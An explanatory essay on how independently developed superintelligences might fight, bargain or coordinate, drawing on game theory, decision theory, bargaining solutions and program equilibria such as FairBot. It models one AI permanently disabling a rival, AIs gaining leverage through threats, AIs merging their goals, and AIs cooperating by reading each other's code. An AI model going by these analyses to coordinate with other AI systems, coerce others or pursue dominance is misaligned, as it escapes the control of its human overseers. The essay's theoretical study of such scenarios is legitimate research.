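# How Independently Developed Superintelligences Might Bargain or Coordinate

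## The question and the concepts it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every domain that matters. Nobody has built one yet, but many companies are trying, and systems from different makers could end up with different goals. If two such systems came to share a planet, or just a universe, each would have to take the other into account. They might fight, strike a bargain, or settle into cooperation without ever negotiating it. The question is which of these outcomes to expect, and under what conditions. Research on this question draws on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) and some cosmology. Most of this research is theoretical, and the answer depends a good deal on how far the two systems can interact.

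### Three kinds of contact

Two systems are in physical contact when each can do more to the other than send messages, such as by seizing its resources, damaging its hardware, inspecting it or trading with it. Rival systems in data centres on Earth would be in physical contact, and so would two expanding civilisations whose frontiers touch. In an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, a human-built AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks.

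For a long time before their frontiers met, those two could only observe each other and exchange signals. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so anyone on Earth who sent a question would wait about five million years for the answer. Neither side could go and check whether the other's description of itself was true.

Other agents cannot even exchange signals. Space expands fast enough that light leaving very distant regions now will never arrive here. Such regions lie outside our light cone, the part of space and time that could receive a signal from us or could have sent us one. LessWrong's entry on trade between agents with no causal contact notes that they cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. They could coordinate only by reasoning about each other.

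### One superintelligence or several

Much of this would not matter, at least on Earth, if a single system took over. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to block any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. Bostrom, a philosopher, thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He cited the long historical trend towards larger political units and the chance that a technological breakthrough would let one agency keep all the others from catching up.

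The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how big a lead one AI would need to prevail over another. The first AI needs time A to prepare an attack that would disable its rival for good. The rival starts after a lag L and needs time D to prepare its defence. The first AI prevails if A is less than L + D. The model assumes that both AIs take equally long to become powerful, so that time doesn't affect the result. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single winner is practically certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defence time, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attacks to be quicker to prepare than defences, partly because a hacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed. Their model also assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can and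 that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, so it is a better guide to which quantities matter than to the odds.

A leader might come to dominate its rivals without attacking them. Economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, an early lead widens. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies this to the country that leads in AI and concludes that, if it tried hard, it could eventually produce more than 99% of world output. The analysis sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

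*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) leans weakly towards an outcome with several systems rather than one. Self-improvement produces a runaway leader only if the leader can double its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a successor model now takes three to six months, and the returns on extra research effort seem to diminish. A leader that could beat any one rival might also lose to a coalition of them. Current leads are also short. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best model with freely downloadable parameters 93 days behind the best proprietary ones on 3 December 2026. That figure compares released models, and a company could be further ahead in private. But three months is roughly the length of one training run, so the lead is small unless self-improvement turns out to be far faster than today's AI research.

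Even if one superintelligence won outright on Earth, most of the question would remain open. Bostrom pointed out that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

### When expanding civilisations would meet

The best-known estimate comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and keeps civilisations like ours from arising there. Their model has three unknowns, and they estimate each one from something observable.

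- The first is how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. If evolution must pass n "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of finishing by time T grows as T to the power n. Earth's history suggests a power of about 6, with 3 to 12 plausible.
- They set the overall birth rate by treating humanity's present date as typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
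- The speed comes from the empty sky. Slow frontiers would leave enormous alien regions in plain view. Fast ones follow so close behind their own light that few observers ever get to see one coming.

The argument for grabby civilisations is that they would explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If advanced life must pass several hard steps to evolve, most of it should appear long after today. But if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, advanced life can only arise independently before they do, so only early civilisations would see an empty sky.

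On these assumptions, our descendants could meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, with a power of 6, the middle half of them meet their first neighbour between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years after they begin. At three-quarters of light speed and a power of 12, the range is 190 to 880 million years. Civilisations can see each other before they meet whenever their frontiers move slower than light. In the faster scenario, the upper quartile is 425 million years for first seeing a neighbour and 882 million for first meeting one, so two civilisations could spend hundreds of millions of years with only signals between them. Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens at the border afterwards, whether war or peace.

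Later work has challenged nearly every part of this argument. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that there were any hard steps. Complex cells, for example, may look like a one-off accident only because the first lineage to evolve them kept others from doing so, or because other lineages that had them died out without a trace. Humans may have evolved late because Earth's surface became fit for them late. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but if they are right, the steep power law loses its main support, and so do the dates based on it.

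Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out hard steps and assumes that expansions start at a constant rate per galaxy. If they began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of light speed, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. At Kipping's galaxy density, one origin per million galaxies puts neighbouring origins about 1.5 billion light-years apart. These figures mean that expanding civilisations can be extremely rare and still meet, though they don't give a date for the meeting.

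The assumption that expansion must be conspicuous is also in doubt. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions it, and Hanson and colleagues concede that if expansion is subtle, we can no longer infer its speed from the empty sky.

The widest disagreement is over what to infer from our own existence. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) finds that the results depend heavily on which rule we use. Under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, there are almost certainly many grabby civilisations in our future light cone. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, and it gives a probability of about 85% that there will be none. That conclusion reverses if planets around stars longer-lived than the Sun can support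 advanced life. Because no theory of such reasoning is generally accepted, estimates of when we would meet a grabby civilisation range from a couple of hundred million years to never.

The dates don't matter for agents with no causal contact. Observations suggest that space is flat or nearly so, and Cook notes that this implies a universe large enough to contain regions entirely cut off from ours.

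### The prisoner's dilemma

Analysing any of these encounters starts with a description of what each party wants. A utility function provides this by giving every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Under uncertainty, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A utility function can include concern for another's welfare, so having one doesn't imply that an agent is selfish.

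In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In this version A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | +1 / +1 | −1 / +2 |
| **A defects** | +2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. A therefore gets one point more by defecting either way, and the same holds for B. This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, so moving there would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Two superintelligences deciding whether to arm against each other would face this game if each did better by arming, whatever the other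 did.

### Playing against a copy

Now suppose B is a copy of A running on another machine, or at least a similar program. Let s be the probability that B does whatever A does.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent takes it. If B makes the same choice as A with probability s, A's expected payoff is s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−1), or 2s − 1, for cooperating and s × 0 + (1 − s) × 2, or 2 − 2s, for defecting. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when s exceeds 3/4. At s = 0.9, the expected payoffs are 0.8 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting.

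Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best in expectation. A's choice has no effect on B's, so a CDT agent uses the same probability p that B cooperates when evaluating either act. Cooperation is worth 2p − 1 and defection 2p, so the agent defects at every s, even against a perfect copy.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. A CDT agent models itself as outside the world it acts on. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that an FDT agent includes its own decision process in its model. When an FDT agent plays against an exact copy of itself, either both cooperate and get 1 each or both defect and get 0 each, so the agent cooperates.

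When the match is imperfect, FDT's recommendation depends on why the two agents resemble each other. Suppose B runs A's procedure with probability q and otherwise chooses independently of A. Cooperating gains A a point in the first case and loses A a point in the second, so an FDT agent cooperates when q exceeds 1/2. If B cooperates half the time when choosing independently, a q of 1/2 makes s exactly 3/4, and the FDT and EDT thresholds coincide. The two theories disagree when the correlation has some other source. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

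Decision theories also differ on whether an agent should act on what it has learned. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the facts of its situation. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two exact copies moves first, and the second sees the first one's move. An EDT agent that moves second and sees cooperation will defect, because it already knows the other player's move and defecting gives it 2 rather than 1. Judged before the toss, this policy averages 1/2 at best (2 when moving second, −1 when moving first), and it gives 0 if the first mover anticipates it. Answering cooperation with cooperation gives 1 in either position, so the updateless agent does that. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats updating as a separate axis, so evidential, causal and functional decision theory each come with or without updating,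 making six theories in all. Holding to a policy whatever one learns also creates dangers of its own when two rivals both do it, which is the problem of commitment races.

The best reason for defecting is that A cannot affect B's move. A friend who could see that move would tell A to defect, whatever it was, and it seems odd to ignore advice that one knows in advance. The best reason for cooperating, as EDT recommends, is that pairs of matching agents who follow EDT get 1 each, while pairs of CDT agents get 0. Defenders of CDT reply that the cooperators were lucky in their opponents, and that each would have done better still by defecting. Defenders of FDT answer that neither could have defected alone, because both agents run the same calculation and it cannot return two answers. However, FDT requires working out what would follow if a fixed procedure returned something other than what it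 does return, and there is no generally accepted account of how to do that. Philosophers have argued over problems of this kind since Robert Nozick published the first of them, Newcomb's problem, in 1969, and they remain divided.

The dispute matters most when the two parties have no causal contact. If they can interact physically or over a slow channel, a CDT agent can have reason to cooperate, because its actions may change what the other does next. Without causal contact, a CDT agent that cares only about its own region has no reason to do anything for the other party, while an EDT or FDT agent still might.

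## Why a deal beats a fight, and how the gains could be divided

Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, both claim the same 100 units of resources. A wants to turn them into paperclips, B wants to turn them into thumbtacks, and neither cares about anything else. If they fight, the fight destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. With an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 80, or 40 units. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each more than 40 units, such as 50–50 or 58–42.

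*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this argument about human states. War always destroys something, so some peaceful settlement would have left both sides better off. The settlements that both prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range. An explanation of war between rational opponents must therefore show why they failed to settle within that range.

A difference in strength moves the range without shrinking it. If A would win with probability 0.9, A expects 72 units from war and B expects 8, so both would do better with any deal that gives A between 72 and 92. Even if A is certain to win, B can hold out for up to 20 units, because A would lose that much by fighting. But if A could seize everything at no cost, it would have no reason to offer B anything.

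### What could still lead to war

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, highly capable AI systems would fail to avoid a conflict that is costly by human standards for one of two reasons. Either the conflict isn't costly by the AIs' own standards, meaning there is no outcome they would all prefer to it, or they are capable of fighting but not of avoiding the fight.

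Spiteful AIs might lose nothing by fighting. Suppose each AI disliked a unit in its rival's hands as much as it liked a unit in its own. An even split would then be worth 50 − 50 = 0 to each, and an even war would be worth 40 − 40 = 0, so neither would gain anything by avoiding war. AIs would also have no reason to avoid a war that destroyed only things they didn't value. Two AIs that valued only metal, for example, might fight over it and ruin cities and farmland in the process.

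If war does cost the AIs something, Fearon's account offers three reasons why they might fight anyway.

**Private information.** Suppose A and B each believe they would win with probability 0.7. Each then expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from war, and no split of 100 gives both of them 56. If each put its chances at 0.6, each would expect 48, and an even split would still satisfy both. Overconfidence eliminates the range of splits both would accept only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1.25.

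Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would estimate the same odds of each side winning a fight. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each wants a good deal and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength or willingness to fight.

A small example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose A makes one final demand, which B can accept or fight. Both know that the odds are even, but A doesn't know how much B minds fighting. A tough B values war at 40 units. A weak B would lose 20 more, so it values war at 20. If A demands just under 60, either kind of B accepts. If A demands just under 80, a weak B accepts, but a tough B fights and A expects 40. If A thinks that B is weak with probability 2/3, the larger demand gives A an expected 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 40 = 66.7, or slightly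 less. That is more than 60, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a one-in-three risk of war.

In Fearon's model, B can't change the risk of war by announcing that it is tough if the announcement has no downside, because a weak B would announce the same thing. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they had expected Russia to bluster whatever it intended. A signal with a downside for the sender can be more convincing, but only if a weaker party would be unwilling to send it. Sending such a signal often means taking a step that itself risks war, like mobilising troops.

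Rivals sometimes withhold information that could help them reach a deal, because revealing it would weaken their position in a war. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and a plan for exploiting them. Telling the Russians this might have made them more willing to compromise, but it would also have helped them prepare.

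Greater intelligence would remove some of these problems. Superintelligences should make fewer reasoning errors, and they might be able to inspect each other's code or hardware. But an AI that had found a flaw in its rival's defences would be in Japan's position, because revealing the flaw would let the rival repair it. Better reasoning wouldn't remove this motive for secrecy, and it might make the secret easier to keep.

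**Inability to commit.** Two AIs can agree on every fact and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7. Each can then expect 56 units by attacking first, so no split is safe, although both would prefer an even split to war. The numbers are the same as in the case of overconfidence, but here both estimates are correct. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each shoot the other in the back if they could. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter an attack, because the victim won't be there to retaliate.

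A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units in each of two rounds, and B would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first round but only 0.2 in the second. A war settles ownership permanently and destroys a fifth of everything still to be divided.

- If B attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 160 = 128 units over the two rounds.
- If B waits, A can push it down in the second round to what it would expect from war, which is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Even if A gives B all 100 units in the first round, B ends up with only 116.

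So B attacks. Both sides would have done better with a promise that B would get 70 units in each round. B would have received 140 in total and A 60, compared with the 32 that A expects from war. But once A is stronger, it has no reason to keep the promise. Fearon points out that the declining side in such cases fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. The rising side can sometimes prevent the war by giving up part of its new strength, as states did when they compensated their rivals with territory.

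This problem could be serious for AI systems, whose relative power might change much faster than that of states. It also doesn't depend on ignorance or poor judgement, so intelligence alone won't solve it. Unlike a state, an AI may be able to rewrite itself so that it will keep its promises, which might solve the problem. But it would still have to convince its rival that it had done so.

**Indivisible goods.** If the two sides want something they can't share, such as a throne, there may be no split that both prefer to fighting. Fearon finds this explanation less persuasive than the other two, because the parties can compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to award construction contracts without a war between families.

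Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose the 100 units are a single object that is useless in pieces, and that war would reduce its value by a fifth. Before a coin toss, each side can expect 50 from it, compared with 40 from war. But whoever loses the toss gets nothing and can still expect 40 by fighting, so the toss only works if the loser is bound to accept the result. Agents that could bind themselves would have little trouble with indivisible goods.

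That leaves secrets and commitment problems as the causes of war most likely to persist between superintelligences. Fearon's theory may fit AIs better than it fits states, because it treats each side as a single rational agent that suffers the harm from its own wars. Political leaders often leave that harm to soldiers and citizens.

### Merging the two goals

A values handshake is a proposed solution to the commitment problem. Both AIs replace their utility functions with the same merged one, such as w times the paperclip function plus (1 − w) times the thumbtack function, where w is between 0 and 1. They would then want the same things, so in the two-round example, A would no longer want to squeeze B after becoming stronger. Neither would have to worry that winning a fight would leave it too weak to survive an attack by a third party, or about what a losing superintelligence might destroy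 in desperation.

Agent A can judge an offer to merge goals by the goal it has now. If the merged goal would lead to more paperclips than a war would, A should accept, even though this means changing what it wants. A must also verify that B has really changed its goal.

The merged function is a weighted sum because of a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If a compromise function ranks one option at least as high as another whenever both parties do, it must be a weighted sum of the parties' own utilities. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who each control their own resources and whose utilities add up across places. If the trade-offs they face are smooth, these agents reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement, only if they all use the same weights.

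In an example from Treutlein, two agents have 10 and 5 units to spend in separate regions, and each cares about what happens in both. The first agent gains one point for every unit either agent spends on its goal. The second has diminishing returns in each region, where y units spent on its goal are worth √(2y) points. If each agent spends only on its own goal, the first gets 10 points and the second gets √10, or about 3.2. If each instead spends 2 units on the second agent's goal and the rest on the first's, the first gets 11 points and the second gets 4. Splitting those 4 units unevenly would waste some of this gain. If one agent spends 3 and the other spends 1, the first agent still gets 11 points, but the second gets only about 3.9. To avoid that waste, both agents have to put the same relative value on the two goals.

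The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Spending 1.5 units per region on the second agent's goal is also efficient, and gives the first agent 12 points and the second about 3.5. Both agents prefer either deal to no deal, but the first agent prefers this one and the second prefers the other.

Giving each side's utility function equal weight doesn't settle how to divide the gains, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. Multiplying B's utilities by 1,000 changes none of B's preferences, but it would let them dominate A's in a simple sum. One remedy is to put all the functions on a common scale first, for instance by giving them the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can leave some parties worse off than if they had made no compromise. Another idea is to weight each side by its chance of winning a war. This gives both sides a reason to arm before they make a deal, and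 a slight advantage in strength might produce a large difference in the odds.

A weighted sum can also fail to pick a particular split. Suppose paperclips and thumbtacks use the same resources and every unit of either is worth one point. With a weight of 0.6 on paperclips, the merged AIs would make only paperclips, and with a weight of 0.5 they would be indifferent between all possible splits. If both goals instead had diminishing returns, with x units worth √x, a weight of 0.5 would give an even split and a weight of 0.6 would give paperclips about 69% of the units. Agents who value every unit equally would therefore have to write the split into the deal or hold a lottery.

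### Two ways to divide the gains

Bargaining theory instead uses a rule to select an outcome directly, and the weights follow from that outcome. The rule depends on which combinations of utilities the parties can reach, including by lottery, and on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails.

The two best-known answers are the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both meet three conditions: the outcome is efficient, it doesn't depend on the units used to express the parties' utilities, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. Each adds its own fourth condition, and the four together allow only one solution.

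The Nash solution adds a fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution adds monotonicity instead. Roughly, if new options raise the most one party could get at every level of the other's utility, that party must not end up with less. The resulting rule selects the efficient outcome at which both parties achieve the same fraction of their ideal gain, which is the most each could gain over the disagreement point without pushing the other below it.

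The two rules can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose A values each of the 100 units equally, B has no use for more than 50, and both get 0 without a deal.

| | A gets | B gets | Product of gains | Share of ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | A 50%, B 100% |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 66.7 | 33.3 | about 2,222 | 66.7% each |

Under the Nash solution, A gets 50. Giving A less wouldn't help B, because B can't use the extra, and giving A more would lower the product of their gains. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A's ideal is 100 and B's is 50, so each gets two-thirds of its ideal, or about 67 for A and 33 for B.

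The two rules give different splits because B can use only 50 of the 100 units. If B could use all 100, both rules would give an even split. The limit doesn't change the Nash solution, because it affects only shares above 50, which B would not have received anyway. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, B gets less, because the limit cuts B's maximum possible gain from 100 to 50.

Both extra conditions have critics. Independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that a party could lose all the options that favour it most and still do just as well. In real negotiations, a party often gives up such options in return for a concession. The Nash solution can also leave a party worse off when a new option becomes available. Suppose A and B could each get 100 points if the other got nothing, or 75 points each from a joint project. Both rules lead to the project. If A and B then discover an option that gives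 A 100 and B 70, the Nash solution switches to it and B loses 5 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead uses a lottery that gives each of them about 77 points on average.

In the earlier case, if A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B insists on the Nash rule, A demands 66.7 units and B demands 50. Their demands total 116.7 units, but only 100 are available, and if neither gives way they both get nothing. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily help. Two rational agents who disagree about the odds of a war should come to agree by sharing what they know, but A and B may already agree on every fact and theorem and still want different rules.

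Human negotiators have the same problem. Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two views of fairness lead to different results, each side picks the one that favours it. He saw this when negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to divide $5 million in savings on ingredients. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could serve as a focal point, an answer that parties settle on because each expects the other to think of it. But Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, finds that which bargaining norms a society could sustain most easily depends on assumptions about technology. Some assumptions favour the Nash solution, others Kalai–Smorodinsky or an equal split of the money. AIs developed in different conditions might therefore have different norms, each supported by a reasonable argument.

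One way to limit the damage is to refuse an unfair demand some of the time. If B thinks that A deserves 50 units and A demands 66.7, B can accept with a probability just under 75%. A then expects slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B considers fair. B expects about 25, which is better than the nothing it would get by always refusing. This strategy runs into trouble when both sides have already locked in their demands, as can happen in a commitment race.

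### Threats and the disagreement point

Both solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, so a party can improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other side. In the first example, each AI expects 40 units from war and both value every unit equally, so the Nash solution gives each of them 50. If A then acquires a weapon that would inflict a further loss worth 40 units on B, without any loss to A, disagreement is worth 40 to A and 0 to B. The Nash solution divides the remaining 60 units evenly, which gives A 70 and B 30. B now gets less than the 40 it expected from war before A had the weapon, even though A never has to use it.

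The threat can help A even if carrying it out would hurt A. If A lost 30 units by using the weapon, disagreement would be worth 10 to A and 0 to B, and A would still get 55 from a deal. In this example, any threat helps A as long as it would hurt B more than A. Both sides therefore have a reason to invest in ways to harm each other, which makes the outcome much worse if bargaining fails.

John Nash later extended his bargaining theory so that the parties first choose what they will do if talks fail, knowing how that choice will affect the deal. Together, their choices form the threat point. Treutlein shows that bargaining from a threat point can leave an agent worse off than it would be at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so the agent might prefer that bargaining had been impossible.

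With three or more parties, some can threaten to leave as a group and make their own deal. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) treat what a group could get by leaving as the minimum the deal must give it, but they measure each party's gain only from what it would get alone. Suppose three AIs share 100 units and each would get nothing by itself, but A and B could secure 80 as a pair. The deal must then give A and B at least 80 in total, which leads to 40 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. If every pair could secure 80, satisfying them all would take 120 units, so no division of 100 would be stable.

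Other work looks for ways to divide gains that don't reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, starts from a solution called CoCo, short for cooperation and competition. In effect, CoCo takes a fallback strategy for each party, works out what would happen if both used theirs, and divides the gains relative to that outcome. It assumes hostile fallbacks, in which each party tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Diffractor looks for kinder fallbacks and describes the problem as open.

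One proposal for dividing the gains is the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It is easiest to understand when B chooses what happens and A can only pay B.

| B's options | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 40 | 20 |
| **Cooperative** | 30 | 70 |
| **Harmful** | 30 | −50 |

The cooperative option has the highest total, 100 units, so the two should agree on it and use a payment to divide the total. Under CoCo, B's fallback is the harmful option, and splitting the gains over that fallback evenly gives B 90 units and A 10. B would get only 60 under CoCo if the harmful option didn't exist. Under the ROSE value, A pays B just enough to make cooperation as good for B as the selfish option. B gets 40 and A gets 60, whether or not the harmful option exists, so B has no reason to create it. When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages over who moves first.

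One drawback of the method is that B gets nothing beyond its selfish payoff for a choice that is worth 50 extra units to A, which seems ungenerous. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE outcomes, so the parties then have to bargain over which one to use. And the method protects only against a general power to destroy what the other side has. An agent can still benefit from threats aimed at particular responses, such as "I will ruin every choice you make except the one I want", though the benefit is proportional to what the threatener stands to gain, not to the harm it could do.

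Refusing to reward threats also requires some agreement on what counts as one, which is hard to reach when the parties dispute who owns the resources. If A regards all 100 units as its own, it will see B's readiness to fight as extortion and offer nothing, while B can reason the same way about A. Each would then refuse to give in to what it considers a threat, and they would fight the war from which each expects 40 units.

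## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Two AIs that would both gain from a deal may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep it. Because they are software, they might be able to solve this problem by reading each other's code. Each could then make its own cooperation depend on what the other's code would do.

Game theorists study this idea with program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses a move for that player. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, calls program games quite a literal model of how such systems might interact. For example, a charity that used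 an AI to decide on its donations could publish the AI's code for other donors' systems to read.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites four separate works that describe it, the first from 1984 and the last by Tennenholtz.

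Suppose B submits CliqueBot in the version of the game used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If A also submits CliqueBot, both get 1. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once. A player who follows causal decision theory can accept this reasoning too, because their choice of program affects what the other program does.

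CliqueBot's weakness is that the two programs must match exactly. An extra space in one of them makes both defect. Both also defect if one says "if we are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other says "if we are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", which is the same rule in different words. Designers could agree on a text beforehand, but AIs developed separately are unlikely to match by accident. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Adding a list of other acceptable programs would help, but only with programs that the designer had thought of in advance.

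### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, a more flexible program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. If everything these axioms prove is true, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

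Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Their cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem is about statements that would be true if they were provable. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. This sounds like getting something for nothing, but for most unproved statements the system can't establish the "if". For FairBots, it follows from their code:

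1. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on how the programs work, so Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

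The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then both FairBots cooperate." Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and combine the two proofs to prove that both FairBots cooperate. The FairBots find this proof and cooperate. So if S is provable, both FairBots cooperate. This conclusion is S, so the argument proves S. Since S is provable and true, both FairBots cooperate.

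The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with the two moves swapped, even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do, about 95% wrongly said that they would defect.

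Unlike two CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages or somewhat different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 1 point when it could have earned 2. Barasz and colleagues see this as a flaw, since many things that aren't agents could count as unconditional cooperators, such as a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host seriously ill. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators.

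No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. FairBot also relies on its axioms being consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove every statement and would make it cooperate with anyone. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, by transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), describes a variant that searches for a proof that would lead it to cooperate and a proof that would lead it to defect at the same time. It still cooperates with itself, but if the axioms were inconsistent, its move would depend on which proof it found first.

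### When the search has a limit

The original FairBot can search forever, which no real machine can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This implies that two FairBots that consider only proofs of up to k characters will cooperate if k is large enough. If k is 10, FairBot defects even against an unconditional cooperator, because no proof that the opponent cooperates is that short.

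Searching for a proof by trying every possible string of characters takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the result, so if both programs try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. An AI might therefore send its rival a proof along with its code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

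Critch and colleagues also listed ten open problems, including what happens when FairBot plays its mirror image. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. Their proof system treats the two moves symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into its mirror image, so the two must make opposite moves. Because FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

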